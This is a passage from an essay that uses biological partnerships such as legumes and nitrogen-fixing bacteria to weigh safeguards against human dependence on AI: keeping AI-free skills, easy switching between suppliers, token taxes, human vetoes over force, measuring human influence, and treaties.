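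Animals have similar kinds of leverage. Reef fish let small cleaner fish eat their parasites, but a cleaner sometimes bites off its client's mucus instead. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to others, or chase the offender, which then behaves better. West and colleagues note that bobtail squid get rid of bacteria that don't glow. Young squid also start without bacteria and take them up from seawater, so each generation can choose its own partners.

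### How reliance on AI compares

| What predicts fusion or dependence | Human reliance on AI | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Group members are clones or close family | Human groups are open and mostly unrelated | Fusion is unlikely |
| Offspring inherit the partner | People and firms acquire AI anew and change models often | Fusion is unlikely |
| The partner supplies something the host always needs | AI is changing from occasional help to a part of daily work | Dependence is likely to grow |
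| The host has other partners to choose from | There are several suppliers, but few offer the most capable models | Leverage is limited |
| The host can live without the partner | Nearly everyone still can, though some firms would find it hard | Dependence is still limited |

Boomsma holds that open societies never become superorganisms, and nothing in the table suggests that people and AI would be an exception. But the features that make fusion unlikely don't prevent dependence, as the tubeworm shows, and they could even make dependence riskier. Bacteria passed only from parent to offspring do well only if their host's family does, but an AI company can prosper while many of its customers decline.

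### Keeping people able to work without AI

Of the main proposed safeguards, preserving the ability to live alone has the clearest support in biology. It gives partners the option of leaving, which Fisher's work on cells suggests can stall a transition. Pea nodules offer a model of how to keep that option. The bacteria that supply nitrogen swell up and can never live freely again, but the lineage stays independent because others in the same nodule remain unspecialised and presumably return to the soil when the nodule dies.

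A hospital or tax office could likewise let most of its staff rely on AI while a few regularly practise working without it. The US Naval Academy took a similar precaution in 2015 when it resumed teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars, a subject it had dropped years earlier, in case an enemy disrupted satellite navigation.

Even a small reserve is much better than none. Suppose a city needs 100 planners who can work without AI, and each planner can train two more per year, who can then teach others. The city would have enough within three years if it started with ten, or five years if it started with one. With none, it would have to find a teacher elsewhere or relearn the methods from old records. Real training is slower, which makes a larger reserve more valuable.

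### Making it easy to change suppliers

The pea experiments support this proposal too, because the plants penalised a mediocre partner only when they had a better one. A company that can move its data and working methods to another supplier can demand lower prices or better terms. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to let customers switch. With AI, being able to switch helps only if the alternatives really differ. If the problem is in the underlying model, customers gain little from a choice of five products built on it.

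Being able to switch easily between AI systems can't replace the ability to work without AI. The tubeworm *Riftia* acquires its bacterial partner anew in each generation but depends on it completely.

Portability might also remove one obstacle to a combined individual. If a personal AI's memory moved easily from model to model, parents could pass it on to their children. This is a distant concern, and letting children start with an empty record would easily address it.

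### Taxes

Taxes on AI could replace the revenue that governments lose as people earn less from work. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that suppliers charge by. At a rate of 10 per cent, a supplier would pay 10 cents in tax for every dollar of use. Cloud companies, whose computers run the models, would check the token counts. Governments would collect the tax where customers use AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Otherwise, most of it could go to the United States and China, because all the leading developers that Irwin and colleagues list are American or Chinese.

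Whether such a tax would protect people's influence is less clear. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that AI, so the tax would do little to keep people employed. But governments would collect more if consumers had money to spend on AI, which would give governments some reason to keep people solvent.

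A government with plenty of revenue from AI might neglect its taxpayers, much as the fertilised plants neglected their bacteria. Taxing everyone would not prevent this if their income came from the government in the first place. A state that gave each citizen $20,000 a year and took back $5,000 would have taxpayers without depending on them for revenue.

Governments could instead give people shares in AI companies, held in their own names. This would give people an income that politicians didn't have to approve each year. Biology can't show whether this would work, because cells and bacteria have no legal property rights. The case for sharing AI income has to rest on economics, political history, and the fact that people without work would need money.

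### A human veto over the use of force

Some proposals would require human approval before a state uses lethal force. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

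Biology supports the general idea that those who can withhold something essential have leverage. Legumes can penalise bacteria because they control the bacteria's food, and soldiers can stop a coup because its leaders need them. A veto would preserve some of that leverage even if machines took over most of the fighting.

The strength of a veto depends on how many people hold it. Suppose each officer has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, and they decide independently. The order would fail 20 per cent of the time if one officer had to approve it, and 89 per cent of the time if ten officers all had to approve it. A ruler who chose all ten for their loyalty could bring the chance of refusal close to zero, so the veto would be stronger if courts or a parliament appointed some of them.

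The biological cases can't show whether a veto would survive once the people holding it had no other role. In the animal and plant cases, the host's power to penalise comes from what it physically controls. A legal veto, by contrast, works only if the machines can't act without the holders' consent, or if someone else can punish a commander who ignores the veto.

### Measuring human influence

Penalties require information about who did what, as the mixed nodules show. Voters can't hold a minister responsible for a decision if they don't know whether the minister or an AI system made it. Governments could publish how many important decisions AI systems make, and how often officials change an AI recommendation. If officials rarely change recommendations, they might be agreeing with good advice or they might not be reading it. An auditor could test this by inserting a few deliberately bad recommendations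 and checking whether officials reject them.

Dependence is harder to observe than influence, and trial periods without AI are the best way to measure it. The age of a partnership was a poor guide to dependence in the study of 106 partnerships, so a recent reliance on AI is not necessarily harmless. Fisher and colleagues also warn that researchers learn little from removing a defensive partner unless the host faces a realistic number of enemies. Similarly, a hospital that switched off its AI in a quiet week could underestimate how much it depends on it.

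Measurement is useful only if people still have the power to act on the results, which is another reason to begin measuring while they do.

### What law can do, and where competition limits it

Unlike any earlier component, people can foresee a loss of autonomy and make sacrifices to prevent it. They can also agree on a rule that binds their competitors as well as themselves and set up courts to enforce it, whereas bacteria had no way to agree on a limit to how many of their genes moved to the nucleus.

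Competition makes it harder to use these advantages. Suppose keeping staff who can work without AI costs a firm $5 million a year, and a firm without them would lose $150 million to an AI failure once every 20 years on average, or $7.5 million a year. Keeping the staff is a good investment. But there is about a 60 per cent chance of ten years without a failure, and in that time a rival that dismissed such staff could charge less and take the firm's customers. A law requiring every firm to keep such staff, much as banking rules require every bank to hold capital against losses, would remove the rival's price advantage.

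Competition threatens some safeguards more than others. Being able to change suppliers saves a firm money, so competition may encourage firms to preserve that ability, although suppliers have reason to resist. A human veto over the use of force is much more vulnerable, because an army that waits for approval could lose to one that doesn't.

Rival countries have no shared parliament, but they can bind themselves by treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, partly by restricting trade with countries that refused to join. These restrictions worked somewhat like the penalties that legumes impose, because they made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. An agreement to keep people in control of armies or essential services could use similar restrictions. It would be harder to maintain than the Montreal Protocol, because industry found affordable substitutes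 for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and a country that secretly kept using them gained no military advantage.
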